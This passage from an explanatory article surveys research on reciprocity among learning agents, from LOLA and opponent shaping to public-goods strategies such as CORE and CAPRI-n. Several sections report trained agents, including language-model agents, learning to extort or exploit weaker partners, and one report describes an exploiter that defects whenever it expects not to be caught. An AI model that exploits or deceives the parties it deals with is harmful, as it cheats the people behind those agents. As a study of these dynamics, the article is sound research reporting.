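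where ρ<sub>CC</sub> is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, ρ<sub>CD</sub> is its average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. Above T it follows a cooperative policy, and below T a selfish one, both trained as before. In the donation game these averages are 2 and −1, so α = 0.05 gives a threshold of 1.85.

They tested the conditional agent in a game called Fishery, whose payoffs match the running example. Two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish appear on one side and swim to the other, where they mature. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so an agent that lets a young fish go gives up 1 and offers its partner 3. Agents trained selfishly caught everything. The conditional agent kept cooperating with cooperative partners and quickly stopped defectors from taking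 full advantage of it.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in the long run, a partner that always cooperates earns the full cooperative reward, and one that keeps the agent's average reward below T earns no more than it would from mutual defection. A partner that has pushed the average too low can speed up the return to cooperation by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

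But a partner can also keep the average just above T. With α = 0.05 in the donation game, it can defect in almost 5 percent of rounds forever without the agent responding. It can also save these defections up. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, it could defect 52 times in a row without the average falling below 1.85.

Luck can make a defector look like a cooperator, or the reverse. In a short game, for example, a cooperative partner may look like a defector because few fish happened to appear. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore simulated many games between cooperators and replaced ρ<sub>CC</sub> with a low result, using the tenth percentile in their Fishery example. Most cooperative partners then meet the threshold, but up to a tenth could still fall below it at any given moment.

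A defection can also do no harm by luck. In one version of Pong, the player who conceded a point lost 2/p points with probability p and otherwise nothing. The average harm was the same as before, but the agent that watched its rewards often couldn't see it. If p is 0.1, for example, a defector can score ten times and still have a 35 percent chance of having done no harm. When p was low and games were short, defectors exploited this agent. They could not exploit approximate Markov tit for tat, which calculated the expected harm of each move instead of waiting for harm to occur.

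### Matching the partner's behaviour

Both of these agents switch between two policies learned beforehand. Eccles and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn to reciprocate during training and match partners who were only partly cooperative. They trained agents called imitators alongside selfish learners called innovators. An imitator receives the game's ordinary reward minus a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between its own recent "niceness" and the innovator's.

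The researchers measured niceness in two ways. In the simpler one, they chose what to count, such as how often an agent had recently cleared waste from the river. In the other, a neural network learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward. In Coins, this network correctly identified taking the imitator's coins as harmful, scoring it −0.35 on average and everything else close to zero. In both versions, older actions count for less, so an imitator eventually forgives.

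In two-player Coins, both kinds of imitator led to more cooperation than selfish learners achieved on their own, but far less than approximate Markov tit for tat, which led to near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think tit for tat did better because a sudden switch from cooperation to defection gives a learner a clearer signal than a gradual change does.

They also tested groups of five, with one innovator and four imitators. In the river game, the innovator periodically went to clear waste and several imitators joined it, and the group collected far more apples than five selfish learners did. In a second game, called Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. On average, selfish agents picked their apples only a tenth of the way through each episode, because little was left afterwards. (Picking at a steady rate would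 give one half.) Groups with imitators also overharvested early in training, but later learned to hold back.

To check whether the imitators were responding to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict every agent's actions in the river game, and used it to estimate how strongly each agent influenced the others. The innovator's influence on imitators using the hand-chosen measure was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for other pairs of agents. For imitators using the learned measure, it was 0.35, compared with about 0.2. Imitators that only copied the innovator's moves performed no better than selfish agents.

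The main weakness is that four of the five agents had a built-in incentive to reciprocate. The experiment shows that a selfish learner will cooperate when everyone around it reciprocates. It does not show that owners would choose to deploy imitators, since each imitator gives up some reward to match the innovator. The imitator also judges its own behaviour with a network trained on the innovator's behaviour, so the learned measure works only if all agents have the same possible actions and payoffs, which would rule out a buyer dealing with a seller.

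### Testing how the partner learns

Agents may also keep learning after their owners deploy them, so a partner that seems to be defecting might still be learning to cooperate. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020), Clifton and Riché therefore apply reciprocity to how the partner learns. In their setup, two owners each choose a learning algorithm. Clifton and Riché look for a pair of algorithms that gives a good overall outcome and where neither owner would gain by replacing its own algorithm.

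Their design, learning tit for tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of the rewards and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. After each episode of 20 steps, the agent compares two explanations of the partner's recent actions: that the partner is learning to cooperate by the same method, with some random exploration, or a flexible model fitted to whatever the partner has been doing. It resamples the recent record many times, and if the flexible model does better in a large enough share of the samples, q, the agent punishes for one episode. It also announces the punishment, so that a partner of the same kind doesn't mistake it for a defection and retaliate.

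Two of these agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Their payoffs ended up within 0.03 of −1. They also learned to cooperate in the game Coins. Clifton and Riché then built an exploiter that ran the same test on its own behaviour and defected whenever it expected not to be caught, but it also ended up cooperating.

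It took advantage of the test before then, however. Over 4,000 steps, the choice of q made a clear difference:

- With q at 0.95, so that it takes strong evidence to trigger punishment, two honest agents averaged −1.11 each. An exploiter that knew the value of q got −0.98 and left its partner with −1.41.
- With q at 0.55, the same exploiter misjudged the test and got −1.81. But two honest agents now averaged only −1.28 and −1.20, because the test also punished partners that were doing nothing wrong.

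In the equilibrium Clifton and Riché worked out between two owners choosing among such settings, one owner deployed an exploiter 12 percent of the time. Against an ordinary selfish learner, the design carried out its punishment but earned little while doing so.

A harder problem is that the owners have to agree beforehand on what counts as a good outcome. Suppose two trading agents can each disclose a flaw every week at a cost of $1, and A's disclosure saves B $3 while B's saves A only $1.20. If both always disclose, B gains $2 a week and A gains $0.20. An agent that maximises the total gain would expect this, because no other arrangement gives a higher total. An agent that aims for equal gains would have A disclose in only 55 percent of weeks, so that each gains an average of $0.65 a week. If A's owner chooses equal gains and B's owner chooses the highest total, B will punish A for cheating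 when A is only following its own standard of fairness.

Even owners who agree on a standard need to know each other's costs and benefits. Clifton and Riché assume they do, but in practice A's owner could exaggerate the cost of disclosure. Under the equal-gains standard, A would then have to disclose less often, and its owner would gain more than the other owner.

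## What happens when agents account for each other's learning?

In the last section's example, agent A began to give up reciprocating just as B was learning that cooperating with A was beneficial. If A had anticipated B's next update, it would have had a reason to keep reciprocating.

### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a learning rule called LOLA. Let θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> be the numbers that set the two agents' policies, and V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> the total rewards the agents can expect. An independent learner changes θ<sub>1</sub> to increase V<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>). A LOLA agent changes it to increase

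V<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> + Δθ<sub>2</sub>), where Δθ<sub>2</sub> = η ∂V<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>.

This is the agent's own value after its partner has taken one learning step of size η. For small steps, the agent's update is proportional to

∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> + η (∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>)(∂²V<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub>∂θ<sub>2</sub>).

An independent learner uses only ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub>. The added product is large when V<sub>1</sub> depends strongly on agent 2's policy and agent 1 can influence the direction in which that policy changes.

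Suppose A and B play a long game with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperates with probability p after B cooperates and q after B defects, starting at 0.9 and 0.2, while B cooperates with a single probability that starts at one half. B's next learning step is η[b(p − q) − c], so raising p pushes B towards cooperation and raising q pushes it away. In A's update, the added term for its effect on B's learning is +6.9η for p and −6.9η for q. The independent learner's term is −0.5 for both, since B cooperates in half the rounds and defects in the other half. A therefore lowers q, and it also raises p if η is above about 0.07, which moves it towards tit for tat, (1, 0). The added term discourages forgiveness, meaning a higher q, because forgiveness weakens B's incentive to cooperate.

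Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. The average payoffs to the agent on the left were:

| | Against an independent learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An owner does better with LOLA whichever learning rule the other owner picks. Going further and assuming that the partner also uses LOLA didn't help. An agent that did so scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, which scored −1.14. In the game Coins, pairs of LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time, while independent learners took coins of either colour.

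A LOLA agent needs its partner's policy, payoffs and learning rule. When agents had to infer the partner's policy from its moves, the share of the coins they collected that were their own colour fell to about 60 percent. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

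### Dropping the assumptions

Later methods removed many of these requirements. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole learning process as a larger game. In each move, the agent chooses a policy for the next episode, and its partner updates between episodes. The agent, M-FOS, learns by trial and error how its partner's learning responds, so it needs no formula for the partner's learning rule. It can also plan across 100 updates instead of one. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it still saw the partner's policy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement by using a neural network whose memory covers many consecutive episodes, which lets the agent track changes in its partner. The method also accounts for the way learners usually update on a batch of parallel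 games, so that a move in one game affects the partner's later behaviour in all of them. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode in this setting, and when Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the M-FOS learning rule, the whole group defected.

Agents trained with either method learned to extort independent learners. M-FOS agents arrived at the zero-determinant extortion that Press and Dyson described, and they also exploited LOLA agents. Yet two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other if they first trained mostly against independent learners and then increasingly against each other.

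### How extortion turns into cooperation

Take the extortioner from the section on two-player games, which cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperated and never after a defection. Two of them earn 0 from each other. But each faces a partner whose two probabilities differ by 0.6, well above the required c/b of one third, so each would gain by cooperating more. If both make small gradient updates in a long game, p and q follow the curve

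(1 − p)² + q² = 0.16

from (0.6, 0) to (1, 0.4). That is generous tit for tat, well within its limit of 2/3. Greedier extortioners don't get this far. If p starts between one third and about 0.53, the gap between p and q shrinks to one third on the way, and learning stalls while the agents still defect some of the time.

Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion gave way to cooperation in simulated pairs. They then trained pools of agents that played in pairs. In pools that mixed learning-aware agents with independent learners, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other, even if they started out always defecting. Playing against independent learners gave them a reason to switch from mutual defection to extortion, and playing against each other gave them a reason to switch from extortion to cooperation. Pools of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because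 no agent could watch another learn and see that reciprocity would have changed its behaviour.

The same account explains why LOLA works even though each agent falsely assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which rewards extortion. A LOLA agent looks only a step or so ahead, so the partner it imagines still plays much like its real partner, another LOLA agent that is hard to extort. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA agents look many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

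### Diverse partners

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* and the work of Meulemans and colleagues, the shaping agents update slowly and learn by watching partners that update quickly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that agents don't need to be divided into slow and fast learners. They work at Google, and several of them also worked on the study by Meulemans and colleagues.

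The agents play 100-round games in pairs, with the payoffs of a donation game where b = 2 and c = 1. Each learner is a small recurrent neural network that remembers everything in the current game. It plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed memory-one strategy with random probabilities of cooperating. The learner is not told which kind of partner it has.

Weis and colleagues trained the learners with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and separately with a method they devised. In their method, the network learns to predict the moves and rewards in a game, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and shifts towards the moves that turn out better. Across ten random seeds, both methods led the learners to cooperate with each other.

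The random strategies helped by giving the learners practice at working out whom they were facing, not by being cooperative themselves. Partway through training, the learners were mostly defecting against those that didn't resemble tit for tat.

To show how this leads to cooperation, Weis and colleagues reproduced each step separately:

1. **Diverse partners teach adaptation.** An agent trained only against random strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy and settle on the best reply within a single game. Its network didn't change during the game. It adapted by using its memory of earlier rounds, which researchers call in-context learning.
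2. **Adaptation makes an agent vulnerable to extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms. It earned about 0.9 per round with their own method and 1.25 with A2C, where full mutual cooperation pays 1.
3. **Mutual extortion leads to cooperation.** They then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, each drew more cooperation out of the other, and the updates between games reinforced the change.

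Each agent in the mixed pool adapts quickly within a game, so others can extort it. It also adapts slowly between games, through which it can learn to extort them.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Learners that trained only against each other ended in mutual defection. So did learners in a mixed pool when each received its partner's identity at the start, either as a fixed strategy's exact probabilities or as a marker for another learner. Because a learner with that information doesn't need to work out whom it faces, it can develop a separate way of playing against other learners that never adapts during the game, which leaves its partner nothing to shape. The second result would be hard to explain if the random strategies merely added useful noise.

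The evidence for the third step is weaker with A2C. Pairs that started as extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues also tuned the A2C settings separately for each experiment. They suggest that language models could reach cooperation by the same path because these models already adapt in context and train on varied material, but the agents they tested were tiny networks playing one game with two possible moves.

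### Language models as shapers and learners

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping on pairs of agents built from Gemma 2, a small language model with about two billion parameters. One agent was an independent learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

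In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two independent learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each per round. When a shaper played an independent learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated enough early on to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly withdrew its own cooperation. It exploited partners whether they started out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. An agent that received extra information about past moves but trained like an independent learner didn't achieve this.

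Shaping could also help both agents. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer. Nine in ten pairs of independent learners settled on hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both agents hunted stag and earned 3.96. In this game, the shaper's interests coincided with its partner's. To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. Its partner, whose payoffs were unchanged, then learned to cooperate and earned 2.86.

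They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this created an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. A designer who wants a benevolent shaper therefore can't simply reward it for everyone's payoffs.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, wanted language models that cooperate without letting others exploit them. They used three two-player dilemmas: a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its moves relabelled A and B, a game of dividing items, and a game of dividing coins after exchanging messages. Language models tend to start out fairly cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in all three games. Agents trained this way could also exploit a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, when it was set to reason only briefly.

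LOLA is impractical for models of this size because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper algorithm called Advantage Alignment. An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than the agent could have expected. Standard reinforcement learning strengthens each of agent 1's moves in proportion to its own advantage at that time, A<sup>1</sup><sub>t</sub>. Advantage Alignment uses

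A<sup>1</sup><sub>t</sub> + βγ A<sup>2</sup><sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>k&lt;t</sub> γ<sup>t−k</sup> A<sup>1</sup><sub>k</sub>,

where A<sup>2</sup><sub>t</sub> is the partner's advantage, γ discounts more distant rounds, and β sets the strength of the added term. If agent 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and training strengthens moves that help its partner. If agent 1 has done worse, training strengthens moves that hurt its partner. The result is a kind of reciprocity that needs no labelled "cooperate" move.

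The trained models achieved higher joint payoffs than models trained in the ordinary way. When Piche and colleagues held one fixed and trained a greedy agent against it, the greedy agent failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. But training requires the partner's advantages, so whoever trains the agent needs to know the partner's rewards. Those are easy to obtain when one laboratory trains both agents, and much harder when the agents belong to competing owners. Once deployed, the agent needs only its own observations.

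### Learning the learning rule

Researchers wrote all the learning rules above by hand. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to serve as the learning rule. After each 20-round match, the network takes the agent's own record of moves and rewards as input and outputs a change to the agent's policy. They trained it to maximise the agent's payoff over 100 matches with the same partner. The partner was a copy of the agent in 40 percent of cases, an independent learner in another 40 percent, and an agent that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected in the rest.

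The rule, called DUOS, learned to treat these partners very differently. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, independent learners cooperated with DUOS in 92.9 percent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4 percent. Lee and colleagues also reran the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. Independent learners then cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, so their earlier cooperation came from how DUOS's policy changed over time, not just from its final policy. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8 percent of the final rounds, and agents from separate training runs behaved similarly.

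During training against a copy, each agent received credit for the average of the two payoffs. This removes the dilemma, so the cooperation between copies is less surprising. The agents learned to exploit independent learners without this averaging.

In two-player tournaments against other learning methods, DUOS had the highest average score over five games. It came first in the prisoner's dilemma despite earning less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, much as tit for tat did in Axelrod's tournaments. It came third in Coins, where its rule had become almost ordinary reinforcement learning, with no shaping. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of the tournaments because their version failed their reproduction tests. That failure is a reason for some caution about Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues built on, although they applied it to very different agents.

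### More than two agents

Every experiment in this section put two agents in each game, including those that drew the pairs from a larger pool. Foerster and colleagues note that LOLA's derivation works for any number of agents, but the method may have very little effect with more than two.

Suppose B learns from its average payoff against 100 partners and treats them all alike. A then has a hundredth of its former influence on B's next step. In the example at the start of this section, A would raise p only if η were above about 7, which makes no sense as a step size for a probability. Any cooperation A taught B would also mostly benefit B's other partners.

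Learning-aware agents face another difficulty in games with more than two players. In the three-player public goods game from the first section, a contributor loses a net half unit for each unit contributed. If one learning-aware agent matched every extra unit, the contributor would recover that half and break even. Contributors gain only if both other players reciprocate, so a single learning-aware agent can't teach the group to contribute.

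The mechanism that Weis and colleagues found may carry over better to large populations that still play in pairs. An agent that adapts within a game responds to its current partner, so the partner's influence on it doesn't shrink as the population grows. But the game has to last long enough for each agent to learn how the other behaves. Their games had 100 rounds, whereas a continuation probability of 0.8 gives an average of five.

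### Cooperation among equals, exploitation of the rest

When a training method reaches cooperation through extortion, its agents also learn to extort. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with each other but continued to extort independent learners, without being told which kind of agent they were facing. Owners of older or simpler agents might therefore keep losing out to better-equipped agents that cooperate among themselves.

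The weaker agent may still gain. The partner of the extortioner with p = 0.6 earns 0.8 per round, compared with 0 under mutual defection. Independent learners earned −1.54 against LOLA agents and −1.99 against each other. In a two-player version of the river-cleaning game, Meulemans and colleagues found that independent learners paired with their agents did more than their share of the cleaning, but earned more than when paired with agents trained by rival methods.

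That defence works against a fixed extortioner, because its partner can always refuse and take the mutual-defection payoff. It fails when the shaper keeps changing its policy, because the learner is always responding to behaviour that the shaper is about to abandon. Garcia Segura and colleagues' independent learner earned 0.10. Given the cooperation rates that Lee and colleagues report, their independent learner can't have averaged more than about 0.63 per round by the end. Either learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, without learning at all.

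A better reply is that the extorted agents need to exist only during training. Weis and colleagues used random strategies that belonged to nobody, and a developer could do the same. Owners of exploited agents also have a reason to upgrade, because switching from independent learning to LOLA against a LOLA agent raises the payoff from −1.54 to −1.04. But this assumes that the owners notice, and in Anthropic's market people rated the deals they got from the weaker model as about as fair as those from the stronger one. The training also leaves agents able to exploit anyone who hasn't upgraded.

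Agents that train only against weaker partners are also poorly prepared to meet an equal. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and both lose badly if neither swerves. In Lee and colleagues' tournament of this game, M-FOS and a successor called SHAPER, which had trained only against independent learners, drove straight. DUOS did not yield to them, and most of their encounters ended in a crash.

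## Can reciprocity work in groups where no one can be singled out?

An agent that stops disclosing flaws to a cheat harms only the cheat, but in a public goods game, as we saw with three players, an agent that stops contributing harms the other contributors as well as the cheat.

Suppose five agents play such a game with a multiplier of 3, so each contributed unit returns 0.6 to every player. Each player's payoff, measured as its gain over keeping its unit, is 2 when all five contribute and 0 when nobody does. A lone free-rider gets 2.4, while the four contributors get 1.4 each. If one of the four stops contributing in protest, the free-rider and the three remaining contributors each lose 0.6, so three quarters of the damage falls on players who did nothing wrong. The protester also gains 0.4, so it looks like a second free-rider.

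A strong enough threat still works in principle. Suppose all five agents stop contributing forever as soon as anyone free-rides. A free-rider then collects 2.4 once instead of 2 in every round, so free-riding doesn't pay as long as

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.4, which means δ ≥ 1/6.

For n players and a multiplier of r, the threshold is (n − r)/[r(n − 1)]. With r = 3, it rises as the group grows but never exceeds 1/3, the threshold for tit for tat in the two-player example. A cooperative equilibrium therefore exists however large the group is.

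But the threat also punishes accidents, and larger groups have more of them. If each player has a 5 percent chance per round of making the opposite move from the one it intended, the chance that nobody slips is 0.95<sup>n</sup>:

| Players | Chance of an error-free round | Average wait for the first slip |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.90 | 10 rounds |
| **5** | 0.77 | 4.4 rounds |
| **20** | 0.36 | 1.6 rounds |

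Twenty players who stop forever after the first missing contribution have only a 13 percent chance of still cooperating in the third round.

A milder threat takes more players to carry out as the group grows. In a group of twenty with the same multiplier, a free-rider gains 0.85 by keeping its unit and loses 0.15 for each unit that another player withholds. At least six players therefore have to withhold their units for a round to make a single act of free-riding unprofitable.

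### Tolerating a few missing contributions

One remedy is to ignore a small number of defections. *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) describes a group version of tit for tat in which an individual contributes in the first round, then keeps contributing as long as at least Θ members of the group contributed in the previous round.

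In the group of five, a single slip ends cooperation when Θ = 5, whereas with Θ = 4 cooperation ends only when two players fail to contribute in the same round, which happens about once in 44 rounds. However, Θ = 4 also lets a permanent free-rider get 2.4 in every round if nobody ever slips, because the other four keep contributing.

Slips make this kind of free-riding less attractive, because the free-rider uses up the group's whole allowance. The next slip by anyone else then ends cooperation, which happens on average between five and six rounds into the game. If δ is above about 0.6, a player does better by contributing. A group that has stopped contributing can start again only if four players contribute by mistake in the same round, which is very unlikely.

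A more basic objection is that reciprocity may never get started in a large group. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this argument in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988). According to Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary, the paper concluded that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless their members are very closely related.

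This is because a rare reciprocator contributes in the first round, finds too few others like itself, and stops, which leaves it worse off than if it had never contributed. Suppose groups form at random, nobody makes mistakes, δ is 0.8, and reciprocators keep contributing only if everyone else does. They then do better than constant free-riders only if enough of them end up in groups with no free-riders. In groups of five with a multiplier of 3, at least 47 percent of the population must already be reciprocators. In groups of twenty the figure is 89 percent, whereas tit for tat in pairs needs only 12.5 percent when b = 3 and c = 1.

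Reciprocity spreads more easily when reciprocators require fewer contributors, but the benefit is limited. In Boyd and colleagues' model, people live in bands drawn from a larger, distantly related population. Reciprocators who needed three contributors in a band of ten could spread from rarity after a modest number of rounds, provided relatedness was not too low. Those who needed ten contributors in a band of forty, with low relatedness, required a very large number of rounds to spread. Strategies that demanded contributions from most of the band were very unlikely to spread at all. Even the tolerant strategies ended up coexisting with a majority of free-riders.

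Relatedness matters here because it makes reciprocators more likely to meet each other. If many owners used the same program, its copies could also meet more often than by chance, which would have the same effect. Unless something makes reciprocators meet more often, the objection applies to programs as much as to people. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, complain that theorists often propose mechanisms for large-scale cooperation that would quickly stop working as groups grew.

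### All-or-none

Groups can restart cooperation if their members treat unanimity as the signal to do so. Under the all-or-none rule, a player contributes only if each of the last k rounds was unanimous, with either everybody contributing or nobody. After a slip, the whole group withholds for k rounds and then contributes again, without anyone needing to know who slipped. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, point out that with k = 1 and two players, this rule is win-stay, lose-shift.

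A player that defects once gains 1 − r/n and then misses out on r − 1 in each of the k rounds of mutual defection. In a long game, defecting therefore doesn't pay if

k(r − 1) ≥ 1 − r/n.

With five players, k = 1 is enough if the multiplier is 3, but k has to be 2 if the multiplier is 1.5. The right-hand side is always below 1, so larger groups barely need a longer memory.

Larger groups cooperate less often, however, because any single error breaks unanimity. With a 5 percent error rate and k = 1, five players following the rule try to contribute in 77 percent of rounds and twenty players in 36 percent, which are also the probabilities of an error-free round. With k = 2, they try in 60 and 13 percent of rounds. A group with a low multiplier needs a larger k, so it cooperates less often.

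All-or-none also requires every player to use the same k. Suppose A uses k = 2 and B uses k = 3. After two rounds of mutual defection, A cooperates but B still defects. Because their actions differ, both start counting again. Without errors, they repeat this forever, and A loses c every third round.

### Counting agreement over the whole relationship

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, designed a strategy called CORE to deal with such mismatches. A CORE player keeps a score between 0 and θ*, starting at 0. The score rises by 1 when both players make the same move and falls by 1 when they don't. The player cooperates only when its score is θ*. If the other player defects at that point, the score drops to 0.

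Give A a maximum of 2 and B a maximum of 3. After two rounds of mutual defection, both scores are 2, so A cooperates and B defects. A's score falls to 0, but B's falls only to 1. Two more rounds of defection bring both players to their maximum together, and from the sixth round on they cooperate. The difference from all-or-none is that B doesn't lose all its progress after a disagreement. (A maximum of 1 is too low for this to work. Against a player with a higher maximum, it produces the same endless loop as before until somebody slips.)

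Zhang and colleagues proved that CORE is an equilibrium in the endless two-player donation game if θ* is at least c/(b − c). In the running example, any θ* of 1 or more is enough, but θ* must be at least 5 when b = 1.2. When both players had the same settings, CORE sustained more cooperation than all-or-none with k equal to θ*. When their settings differed, CORE players still cooperated at high rates, while cooperation between all-or-none players fell almost to zero in some cases.

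CORE also did well when populations evolved by imitation. Adding it to the set of all 65,536 deterministic strategies with a two-round memory raised cooperation sharply once θ* was high enough. It also outperformed a library of more than 200 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma when b was at least 1.4 times c. However, a moderate θ* worked best. When versions with every value from 1 to 50 competed, those with low values failed to keep out other versions, and those with high values took too long to recover from errors.

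These results are for pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report a three-player version and say that CORE could in principle work in larger groups. If the larger version counted unanimous rounds, then in a group of twenty players who each made errors 5 percent of the time, errors would break unanimity and lower scores in nearly two rounds out of three, so the players would seldom reach a high θ*.

### Friendly rivals in groups

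All-or-none lets a free-rider keep its profit. In the five-player game, the defector gets 2.4 and the others 1.4, and then everyone gets 0 for k rounds. Murase and Baek's own strategy, CAPRI-n, takes the profit back. It is a friendly rival, which means that a group using it recovers full cooperation after errors, and no co-player can earn more than it does in the long run. Its name comes from five rules:

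1. **Cooperate** if everyone contributed in the last round.
2. **Accept** punishment by contributing if, since the last round of full cooperation, you have defected at least as often as every other player.
3. **Punish** by withholding if someone has defected more often than you since then.
4. **Recover** by contributing if nobody remembers a round of full cooperation but all players except one contributed in the last round.
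5. **In** all other cases, withhold.

The strategy remembers the last 2n − 1 rounds, where n is the number of players, which is nine rounds for five players and 39 for twenty. The first three rules apply only while no player has defected at least n more times than another in those rounds.

Suppose A defects by mistake in the five-player game. In the next round, A contributes alone and gets −0.4, while the other four withhold and get 0.6 each. Everyone has now defected once and earned a total of 2 over the two rounds, so they all go back to contributing. Withholding still lowers everyone's payoff, but the group singles out A by leaving it as the only contributor in that round. This requires players to know who defected, whereas players using threshold or all-or-none strategies need to know only how many contributed.

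Murase and Baek argue that the strategy works in groups of any size if slips are rare enough. A group of n players can correct any n − 1 slips, so it takes at least n slips to cause lasting defection. Cooperation resumes if only n − 1 players contribute by mistake in the same round, so as slips become rarer, the group spends almost all its time cooperating. They confirmed by calculation that the strategy meets their criteria for two and three players, and simulated groups of four. With one slip per 10,000 moves, groups of two, three and four cooperated 99.9, 99.7 and 97.8 percent of the time.

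They also simulated evolution by imitation in groups of two and three. Against memory-one strategies, the three-player version took over populations across a wide range of population sizes and benefits. None of five million random mutants with the same memory length was more likely to replace it than chance alone would predict. Murase and Baek have not proved that this holds for all mutants in groups of three or more, and they describe a kind that might succeed. It would behave like CAPRI-n while rare, then stop cooperating with it once mutants were in the majority.

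Murase and Baek's claim that "the n-person social dilemma is solved" is too strong for groups that make mistakes as often as the one in our example. With a 5 percent error rate, the five players make more than four mistakes in about 7 percent of nine-round stretches, which is more than the rules are guaranteed to correct. If the group falls into constant defection, it will wait more than 30,000 rounds on average for four players to contribute by mistake in the same round. Murase and Baek acknowledge that a fixed error rate could limit group size.

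### Evolved strategies and learners

In all these simulations, strategies spread because successful players had more offspring or more imitators. No player learned its strategy from its own experience, which would be difficult. Suppose a group's members are learning to follow the threshold rule, with the threshold at 80 percent of the group. Early in training, each member still contributes almost at random, about half the time. In a group of five, one learner's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold in 25 percent of rounds. In a group of twenty, its contribution is decisive in only 0.7 percent of rounds. In all other rounds, contributing lowers the learner's payoff and doesn't affect whether the others continue.

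CAPRI-n would be even harder to discover. Five players can produce about 35 trillion possible histories over nine rounds, although Murase and Baek note that a player mostly needs only the last moves and a count of defections. The five-player test by Eccles and colleagues doesn't show whether learners can find such rules, because four of its five agents had a built-in incentive to reciprocate.

### When one partner's behaviour affects another's treatment

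Playing in pairs should avoid these problems by letting each player retaliate against the one that cheated it, but only if players respond to each partner according to what that partner did. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when they don't, in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*. If B trades with both A and C, and C has just cheated B, then with probability γ, B treats its next partner, A, according to what C did. B might do this because it confuses the two or because it passes on the treatment it received.

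If everyone else plays tit for tat, one constant defector eventually turns the whole population into defectors, however small γ is. Each wrongly punished player retaliates, and may then punish someone else by mistake. Ordinary slips don't spread like this, since they affect only the two players involved.

Generous tit for tat can limit the damage. Reiter and colleagues placed a defector among 15 players who forgave a third of defections, with b = 3 and c = 1. When everyone played everyone else, the forgiving players earned more than the defector for values of γ up to 0.41. When the players formed a ring and played only their two neighbours, they did so for values up to 0.85. A player with two partners has often just played the same one, and crosstalk then has no effect.

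Crosstalk makes forgiveness necessary but also limits how much players can afford. In a large population where everyone plays everyone else, only a share 1 − γ of a player's responses depends on how that partner behaved. The highest safe rate of forgiveness therefore falls from 1 − c/b to

1 − c/[b(1 − γ)].

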